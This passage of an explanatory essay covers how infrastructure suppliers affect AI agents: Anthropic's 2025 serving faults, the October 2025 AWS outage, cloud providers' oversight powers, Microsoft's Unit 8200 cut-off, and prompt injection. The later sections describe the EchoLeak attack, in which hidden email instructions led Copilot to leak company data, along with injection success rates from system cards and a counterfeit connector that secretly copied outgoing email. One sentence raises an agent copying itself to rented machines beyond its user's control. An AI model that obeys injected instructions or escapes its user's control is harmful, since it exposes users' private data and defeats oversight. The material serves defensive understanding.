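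More people using agents were affected than those percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. As with faulty tool calls, a small risk per request adds up over a long task. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30).

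Anthropic's routing was "sticky", however, so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. One programmer might therefore get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing.

Misrouting was much less common on the two clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic began rolling out its fix on 4 September and finished on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

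### Corrupted output

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers that ran its own service. A feature meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

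A reader can ignore a Thai greeting in the middle of a paragraph. In a tool call, the same stray characters could make the request unreadable, or pass a format check in a field that accepts any text, such as the name on a booking. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it installs a change. The test should catch a repeat of this fault, but it can't catch a wrong word made up of expected characters.

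### A defect in the compiler

The third fault could produce that kind of error. To choose the next token, the software finds the most likely candidates. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so this means comparing numbers held on many chips, which takes time. Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k, which finds roughly the k most likely tokens. It may miss a few unlikely candidates, which hardly matters. But a defect in XLA:TPU, the compiler that produces instructions for Google's chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token.

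Suppose that an agent is filling in the day of a meeting and the right answer is Thursday. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| Next word | Normal probability | Probability once "Thursday" is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday | 0.60 | None |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| Wednesday | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| Friday | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 |

The three remaining probabilities add up to 0.40, so the software divides each by 0.40 to make them add up to one again. Tuesday, previously an unlikely choice, is now the most likely. At a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely candidate, the agent would always write Tuesday instead of Thursday, and the resulting tool call would still be valid.

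If the missing word had probability p, the chance of every other word is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). The fault therefore does the most damage when the missing word was highly probable. If the right word had a probability of 0.98, the model would normally choose a wrong word 2% of the time, but with the right word missing it does so every time.

The defect's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. Anthropic added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, causing the software to drop it. The compiler's default settings allow such conversions, and Anthropic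 came to regard this as expected behaviour.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which it believed it no longer needed. Removing the workaround exposed the separate defect in approximate top-k that it had been hiding.

The defect appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the defect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the defect on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

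Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with exact top-k. The company had avoided the exact method because it was once far too slow, but found during the investigation that this was no longer true. Checking earlier whether the shortcut was still needed might have prevented the episode.

### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic fixed the routing fault 30 days after it began. Before deploying a change, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries it on a small group of users. These checks missed the problems users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a programming agent that writes one bad line may correct it two steps later and still pass the test.

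Benchmarks are also too noisy to reveal a rare fault. When a model scores 80% on a test of 500 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower the score by less than one point, and only if the test requests passed through the faulty part of the system. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, and has developed tests that more reliably distinguish working installations from broken ones.

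Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback, so they often could not see the examples they needed. Loosening the rules would speed up repairs, but it would also let a host read its customers' private work. Anthropic says it will instead build better tools to investigate the reports users choose to send.

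The reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't connect the two at first.

Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. A check that the most likely token is still on the list would be easy to write. It might have passed when run in isolation, because the defect depended so much on the surrounding operations. But running it under the settings used for customers would have tested for the defect more directly than another benchmark.

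### What the suppliers contributed

Anthropic's changes triggered all three faults, though Google's compiler contributed to one of them. Nothing in the postmortem suggests that Amazon or Google caused a fault by the way they ran their clouds, and customers on those clouds were unaffected by two of the faults. The case is therefore weak evidence that compute providers often change how agents behave. It does support the more limited claim that a defect in a supplier's component can change what a model writes, and can go unnoticed until a customer changes something else.

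It also matters which service a customer uses to reach Claude. The routing fault's peak rate across all Sonnet 4 requests was nearly 90 times the peak Anthropic gives for Bedrock. In late August 2025, a test like Moonshot's could have given a cloud a lower score because it did not reproduce Anthropic's errors.

### When a supplier stops working

A compute provider's effect on an agent is much more obvious when the provider's service fails outright. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted its data centres in Northern Virginia. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+ among the affected services. Perplexity's browser Comet, which includes an agent, also went down, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity and Comet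 Browser Back Online After AWS Outage* (2025).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the disruption to a conflict between copies of a program that updates the internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to do it.

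Perplexity noticed the outage about six minutes after it began and identified AWS as the source within 45 minutes, according to the times in Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025), a copy of Perplexity's status log. Anthropic took weeks to find faults that left Claude running. A supplier that stops working may be less dangerous to an agent's user than one that keeps running with slight errors.

Stopping in the middle of a task has its own risks, though. The error rates and recovery times that the companies reported don't show how many agents stopped halfway, but AWS's account of events gives a good idea of what an agent there would have faced. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so the agent's program might have survived. For nearly three hours, however, it could not have made a new connection to DynamoDB. If it kept its notes there, it could not have looked up what it had done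 or recorded what it did next. An agent that needed a new server would have struggled to get one for much of the following morning.

AWS also held back some background jobs to serve requests that needed an immediate answer, and cleared the last of that backlog at 2.15 pm. Work that a user gives an agent may well run in the background. A scheduling assistant could therefore have sent an invitation to a breakfast that was already over. It could also have booked a room, lost its connection before saving the confirmation, and booked a second room when it restarted. App makers can prevent double booking by giving each booking a unique number, so that the venue's system can detect a repeat.

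An agent can also lose a tool while its model keeps running. During a Microsoft 365 outage that began on 12 November 2026, OpenAI warned that its Microsoft connectors might refuse new connections and some tools might malfunction, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). An agent that can't reach an inbox may treat it as empty.

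### Service credits

Cloud contracts commonly promise a certain level of availability each month, and if the provider falls short, the customer can claim service credits, which are discounts on its bills. The size of the credit depends on which service the contract measures. October has 744 hours, so a database that was unavailable for the 2 hours and 52 minutes of the DynamoDB fault would have been available for 99.6% of the month. For a service that was down for the whole event, more than 14 hours, the figure would have been 98%.

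Credits are usually a share of the customer's fee, regardless of its losses. If an app firm pays $500 a month for a database and its contract grants a 10% credit, it gets $50 however many bookings it lost. The app's users have no contract with the cloud company and get nothing from it.

Very large customers can presumably negotiate better terms. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX says Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. At that price, a proportional refund for a three-hour outage of all the capacity would be about $5 million.

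That agreement became relevant on 3 September 2026, when Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceX's chatbot Grok all failed at about the same time. SpaceX's AI business blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that no public information confirmed a common cause. OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error that began more than an hour after Claude's first errors. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that people leaving Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT in large numbers.

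Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several companies, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A programmer whose agent stopped that morning could trace the failure to Cursor and then to Claude, but could only guess whether it had started in Memphis.

### Who answers for Claude and for the cloud

Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour in all three of the 2025 faults, and Google's compiler contributed to the third. AWS cut agents off from the services they needed to finish their work, but did not alter what any model would write.

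Anthropic was also best placed to prevent its faults, by testing the servers customers used and dropping a shortcut it no longer needed. The compiler's engineers could have found their defect earlier and spared every customer who used the same operation. In the AWS case, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies. But some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, temporarily lost access in every region because Redshift relied on a service in Virginia. Even an app firm that buys spare capacity can't easily discover that two apparently separate services share a weak point.

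In August 2025, users knew that something was wrong with Claude and Anthropic knew that they were complaining, but nobody had worked out the causes. Firms that had built agents on Claude could not have found the causes from outside. AWS engineers identified the source of their own outage within 50 minutes, but customers could not open support cases through the usual channels until about two hours after that.

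Anthropic gave its explanation voluntarily, so the firms that relied on it had no say in what it covered. They can complain under their contracts or move to another model. AWS owes its customers whatever credits their contracts provide. In some sectors, such as European finance, regulators can also question critical cloud suppliers directly. A person whose agent booked the wrong day has a claim against the firm that sold the app, though that claim may not be heard. The firm may have had no way of knowing that the word "Thursday" had gone missing.

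## Cloud providers as record keepers and as the party that can switch an agent off

A cloud company can stop agents deliberately by closing a customer's account, and the AWS outage of October 2025 stopped some by accident. The company's records can also help investigators work out who was running what. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments should use both the records and the power to close accounts, and should give compute providers legal duties related to the AI on their machines.

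### Four jobs for a compute provider

Regulators mostly depend on AI companies to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues see the compute provider as a second source of information, because the largest AI systems need data centres that few firms can afford to build. They point out that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and act to stop illicit payments. Their proposal gives compute providers four jobs:

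- Security means protecting the models and data in the data centre, for example by guarding the building and its network so that thieves can't copy a model's weights.
- Record keeping means storing basic information about who used how much computing power, and when. After an accident, investigators could use it to trace a system to the company that ran it.
- Verification means checking what customers claim. If a developer says it trained several small models and not one large one that it would have had to report, the provider can compare this with how its machines were used.
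- Enforcement means restricting access, for example by refusing capacity to a developer that lacks a required licence.

Cloud companies already do much of the first two jobs for business reasons. Heim and colleagues think the companies' usual security is good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

The proposal has two limits that matter for agents. It concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few large companies can train. It also covers only rented or owned hardware on which a company can run any software it likes. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, so their term "compute provider" does not cover the model hosts that most app makers use. They add that similar measures could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too.

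### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six of them about the data they collect.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Who the customer is |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | The most computing the customer could have done |
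| Data-centre measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | The type and amount of work |
| Measurements inside a machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | The type and amount of work, more precisely |
| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No | Which model is running and what it is doing |

The amount of work is the easiest thing to estimate:

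operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed in use × time

Heim and colleagues work out which customers could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in American policy at the time. A customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for 90 days, assuming the chips ran at 34% of their peak speed. Hardly any customers rent that much, so a provider could identify those that do from its billing records alone.

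It is harder for a provider to tell what type of work a customer is running. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on measurements of over 3,000 workloads could tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, so real customers' work would probably be harder to classify. A provider that was wrong about one customer in 20 would also report many innocent companies to the regulator.

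A provider cannot tell from these measurements whether a model is helping with homework or emptying a bank account. Heim and colleagues suggest that rules for deployed systems could take account of their scale, access to the outside world and ability to act with little supervision. A provider can estimate scale from its bills and measure internet traffic, but it cannot tell from either whether anyone is supervising the system.

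A harmful agent may not need much computing power. Kimi K2 can run on 16 processors, compared with the 60,000 in the training example. A scheme that screens customers by how much computing power they use would miss a fraudster running a scam agent on 16 processors, even though it would identify a company training the next frontier model.

The sealed processors that can certify what a host is running might narrow the gap. A customer could use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing the provider any code or data. Heim and colleagues say that developers have yet to fully prove these techniques in commercial use. The techniques would also help most with customers who want to prove something, which fraudsters do not.

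### A second party that can stop an agent

In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues leave compute providers off their list but do suggest a role for them when an agent is causing harm and its user can't or won't stop it. They suggest that society could encourage redundancy, so that the system deployer and whoever operates the data centre or owns the chips can also turn the agent off. They add that either could bear some of the responsibility if it could have halted significant ongoing harm and did not.

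How useful this is depends on whether the provider can stop only the agent at fault. Suppose the scheduling assistant malfunctions and sends strangers a hundred invitations a minute. The app firm can switch off that one assistant. The model host can cut off the app firm, which stops the assistant for all its users. The company that owns the chips may have only the host as a customer, and the host's servers may be handling requests from thousands of other apps. The chip owner could then stop the invitations only by cutting off those other apps too.

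A different cloud company may run the app's own software. That company could close the app firm's account without affecting anyone else's agents, which would help if the firm did not respond or refused to act.

The compute provider matters most when a customer rents chips directly. Someone who installs an open-weight model on rented machines to run a scam is the host, the deployer and the user, and has no wish to stop, so the provider may be the only other party that can stop the scam. The same would be true if an agent copied itself to rented machines beyond its user's control, a possibility Shavit and colleagues mention.

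Even then, the provider has to know which account to close. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, since providers do it routinely, but they say that stopping a particular model is not currently possible without looking at the customer's code or data. In one of their own examples of enforcement, a provider disables an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, but given this limit, the provider would currently have to learn about the worm from somebody else.

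Shavit and colleagues also suggest automatic shutdowns, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too far. A sudden influx of new jobs from unknown accounts might trigger one. A provider could detect this from information it already has, but a popular new app might cause a similar influx on its first day.

### The American rules and their repeal

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave American cloud companies part of the role that Heim and colleagues describe. It required firms to report the existence and location of their largest computing clusters. It also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and report them to the Department of Commerce.

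In early 2024, the department proposed a rule to put this into practice. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Critics said the rule would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American clouds less competitive. Heim and colleagues wanted to check only customers using enough computing power for frontier AI, but to include Americans as well as foreigners.

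These measures would have done little about a runaway agent. The order's 10²⁶ threshold applied to training a model, not to running one. The only customers the government could have made providers cut off were foreign ones with a pattern of using American clouds for malicious cyber activity.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but did not repeal the statutes behind it. One lets a president control transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency, and another lets the government demand information from companies about their industry. A later president could therefore issue a new order with similar duties for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues thought that the existing powers fell short for American customers and that Congress would probably have to legislate.

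A cloud company can cut off a customer without relying on a statute, because its contracts usually let it act against customers who break its terms of service.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off data storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The case is an example of a cloud company deciding whether to cut off a customer whose data it would not read, although as far as anyone has reported, the dispute did not concern an AI agent.

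Microsoft had already investigated once, after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025, it said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

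On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) describes allegations that the unit had collected and analysed millions of calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again.

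The investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the records supported elements of the Guardian's report, including details of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* identifies the unit affected as Unit 8200, the military's elite spy agency. Microsoft's other work with Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

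Some accounts of the decision go further than the evidence Microsoft published. BBC's *Microsoft cuts off some services used by Israeli military unit* states that the investigation found Microsoft's technology had been used for mass surveillance. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the contents of the stored data. A large storage bill is consistent with millions of recorded calls and with many other things. Microsoft had to weigh its records together with what the Guardian's sources said.

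The records still let Microsoft check a specific allegation without reading a customer's files, but they were much less useful for discovering the problem. The first investigation, which also had access to Microsoft's documents and staff, had found nothing wrong three months earlier. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Cloud companies that relied only on their own records to find misuse would probably miss cases like this one.

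Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, appeared in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. It announced five sets of changes, none of which involves inspecting what customers store. They include better checks before national security contracts, more guidance for employees and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

### Privacy

Microsoft might have settled the question about the phone calls by reading the ministry's files. But hospitals, newspapers and law firms use the same cloud and rely on Microsoft not to read their files.

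Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme uses billing data and technical measurements and doesn't require providers to read anything. It concerns a few large companies, whose data has less legal protection than individuals' data. Providers could keep most of the information to themselves and report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

This reply works well when the aim is to find companies training frontier models, but less well for agents, since a provider looking for a scam agent on 16 chips would have to watch its small customers too. Shavit and colleagues accept that a chip operator may need to know roughly which agents it is running before it can stop one, but they leave open how little information would be enough.

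Governments could also demand the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. As a safeguard, they propose sealed processors, which would prevent a provider from reading customers' data and so from handing it over. But these processors would also make it harder for a provider to confirm a complaint about a customer.

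### Splitting the work or moving it

A developer could try to avoid a reporting threshold by training part of a model on each of several clouds, much as money launderers split a large payment into small ones to avoid notice by banks. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be hard, because each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and would struggle to find that many with enough capacity. Providers could also share information and monitor how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total.

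This defence depends on training being hard to split across providers. But a thousand copies of a scam agent don't need to communicate with one another, so their operator could run each copy on a different cloud under a different name, and no provider would see anything unusual.

A customer can also move to another provider. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer its data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's decision ended its own part in the surveillance but may only have interrupted the surveillance itself.

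Heim and colleagues propose international rules, modelled on those against money laundering, to counter moves to another country. Countries that refused to join might lose access to the most advanced chips. They admit that cutting off access could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in chipmaking. A chip embargo would also do little about an agent that needs only 16 processors.

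### Clouds with interests of their own

Some developers, such as Google, train their models in their own data centres, so there is no independent cloud company to check on them. Heim and colleagues include such firms in their scheme so that a developer can't escape it by calling its computing "internal". But they recognise that a company has little reason to report itself, and that close partners such as OpenAI and Microsoft have strong incentives to collude because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, licences for compute providers and, where necessary, direct inspections, which would leave the regulator doing most of the work that the intermediary was supposed to take on.

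If a cloud company has a duty to check how customers use its chips, and it competes with some of them, it may learn about a rival's plans or find a reason to delay them. Heim and colleagues note that other industries limit how a platform's owner may do business on it, and think similar limits could help here. They expect the effect on competition to be small because the scheme covers only work that costs tens of millions of dollars or more. But the customers who spend that much include the companies most likely to compete with the cloud company's own AI.

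Ordinary contracts can already give a company the power to cut off a competitor's computing capacity. SpaceX, whose chatbot competes with Claude, can stop supplying Anthropic with capacity on 90 days' notice. A supplier with that right could use it because of how a customer's AI behaved or for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

Being able to cut off customers also gives a private company serious power. Smith defended the decision about Israel's Unit 8200 partly by writing that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls such decisions private "kill switches" that can limit a state's surveillance programmes, and argues that this new power brings new responsibilities. Someone who approves of the Unit 8200 decision might strongly object if a cloud company cut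 off a human rights group under pressure from a government.

Microsoft did hire an outside law firm, discuss the decision with the ministry and give the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. A small app firm would be unlikely to get the same treatment. Heim and colleagues want governments to set formal rules for when providers may deny access, along with a process for appeal and correction. That would restrain cut-offs that a regulator orders. But they also encourage providers to expand their own terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative, and customers would need a right of appeal at least as much in those cases.

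### Stopping an agent halfway

Switching an agent off can also do harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is stopped after inviting only two of five people to a meeting. They suggest that agents prepare for this, for example with a script that would tell the two guests that the meeting may not happen.

This works well when the user switches the agent off. But if a cloud provider closes the account, the script may disappear along with the agent, unless the app firm keeps it with another provider. Shavit and colleagues also mention a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. A cloud provider could not recognise such an agent from its power use. For doubtful cases, Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as reducing a customer's capacity while the provider investigates.

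The risk that a shutdown will itself cause harm matters in deciding whether a compute provider should be liable for harm it could have halted. The provider hasn't changed what the agent does and usually can't see that anything is wrong. If it were liable anyway, it would have good reason to monitor everyone and shut down anything that looked odd. Shavit and colleagues worry that people could abuse shutdowns to police harmless uses of agents. With no liability at all, though, a provider could ignore complaints and keep collecting its fees.

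It seems fairer to make the provider responsible once it receives a specific and credible complaint, because it then has both the knowledge and the power to act. The complaint would have to reach someone who could act quickly. Microsoft announced its decision 50 days after the Guardian's article. An assistant sending a hundred invitations a minute would send 7.2 million in that time. With agents, a provider would often have to pause the account before investigating, and it should restore service quickly if the complaint turned out to be wrong.

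## Emails and tools from outsiders: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A cloud company affects an agent through machines it owns, under a contract with a customer. Someone who emails the agent's user has no such machines or contract, but can still change what the agent does if the agent reads the email. So can the author of a shared document, or the programmer who wrote the connector the agent uses to send email.

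### Why a model can take material for an instruction

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a customer on a booking site enters his name as "Delete All Bookings", well-written code passes the name to the database in a slot that holds only data, and the database stores it like any other name. A language model has no such slot. It receives one sequence of tokens containing the system prompt, the user's request and the text of every email the agent opens.

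The template's markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey the deployer and the user rather than the text of an email. But training only makes models likely to obey the right party, so an outsider who finds the right wording can still get a model to follow an instruction. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, a cofounder of the startup Aim Security, calls the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process" the basic design flaw of agents.

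Training a model to ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't solve the problem, because its job includes following some of them. The consultant probably wants her scheduling assistant to comply when a client writes "please send the agenda to my colleague Ana as well", but she doesn't want it to comply when a stranger asks just as politely for last year's accounts. The requests differ in who is asking and what the consultant would want, and the wording may not reveal either.

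The damage depends on what else the agent can do. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions, since an attacker can then make the model send the data out. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has nothing private to disclose poses a much smaller risk.

### What EchoLeak exposed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search a user's emails and company files the user is allowed to see. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months studying how it worked, and in January 2025 they found that an outsider could obtain a company's data by sending one of its employees an email with hidden instructions.

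The employee didn't have to click on anything. Copilot scanned incoming mail in the background, so it could read the message, follow the instructions and expose internal information to the sender. The attack also hid the source of the instructions from the employee. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the leak could include anything in the model's context, such as the chat history and files Copilot had fetched.

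The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Its record at INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had finished the fix. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a fix of this kind, and that it took so long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new type of problem.

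Microsoft said that no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that, according to the company, nobody had exploited the flaw outside research. Aim's page also cites Microsoft on this point, so the only source is Microsoft, which is probably the only company with the records to check.

Aim and Microsoft knew about the flaw in January, but customers didn't learn of it until June. Aim says that Copilot's default settings very likely put most organisations at risk. Customers could have set Copilot to ignore emails from outside the company, but they had no particular reason to do so. A public warning in January would have given them one, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw. Aim was probably right to wait, for the sake of Copilot's customers, but the makers of similar agents learned of the danger five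 months later than they might have.

In June 2026, after this repair, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Copilot through which an outsider could obtain data. The security company Varonis had found it, and The Next Web reported that the attack needed one click by the user. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, although its numerical score is only 6.5, and states that the company had already fixed it and nobody had exploited it.

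### How often attacks succeed in 2026

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that reports their tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 realistic scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

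Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among the other companies' models, 16.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may have included some. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the ranking, but people outside the company devised the attacks.

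Repeated attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol helped less than they would have if each had an independent 3.1% chance of success. In that case, 15 attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), nearly twice the measured rate. The difference is presumably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. But an attacker using email can also try many victims once each. At a success rate of 0.2%, the same message read by 10,000 agents would work on about 20 of them.

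Anthropic also tested attackers who adjust their methods as they go. A scenario counts as broken in the table if at least one attempt succeeded. All the results are for models that reason at length before acting.

| Task | Model | Attempts per scenario | Broken, safeguards off | Broken, safeguards on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Programming | Opus 5 | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
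| Operating a computer through its screen | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Opus 5 | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing the web | Opus 5 | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the first two kinds of task, the safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browsing test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack had to get past both.

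Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try many times. In the programming test without safeguards, about 45 of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded (0.56%), but those successes were spread across nearly a third of the scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get 200 attempts or know the target so well, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Opus 5's perfect browsing score with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't show that the risk is zero. By a standard approximation, an attacker who fails in all of n scenarios might still succeed in up to 3/n of similar ones, or 2.3% here. The score is also for Anthropic's product with its strongest safeguards switched on. A firm that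 builds its own browsing agent on Opus 5 without adding protection should expect attacks to succeed in closer to 11 of 129 scenarios.

Scores can also get worse when the test gets harder. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that no attack on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in a programming test, even with 200 attempts. In July's test, attacks on its successor, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23 of 40 programming scenarios. Stronger attacks seem a more likely explanation than a weaker model.

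Academic tests on smaller models also show that a count of attacks can mislead. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to resist attacks found by two automated tools, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). One tool supplied 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks then succeeded on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks after the model trained on the larger collection, and on up to 11 after it trained on the smaller one. The researchers think both tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. A developer's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the developer also describes how different the attacks were.

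Strict filtering can also keep an agent from doing its job. In the same research, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method, but it discarded every document it flagged, including the information the agent needed. When an attack was present, the agent completed the user's task only 16% of the time.

### A connector that copied every email

Suppliers of an agent's tools can compromise it without deceiving the model. Postmark, a service that sends email for apps, publishes a connector that lets AI assistants use it. In September 2025, a developer unconnected with the company uploaded a copy of this connector to npm, a public library of software packages, under the name postmark-mcp. A later version added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

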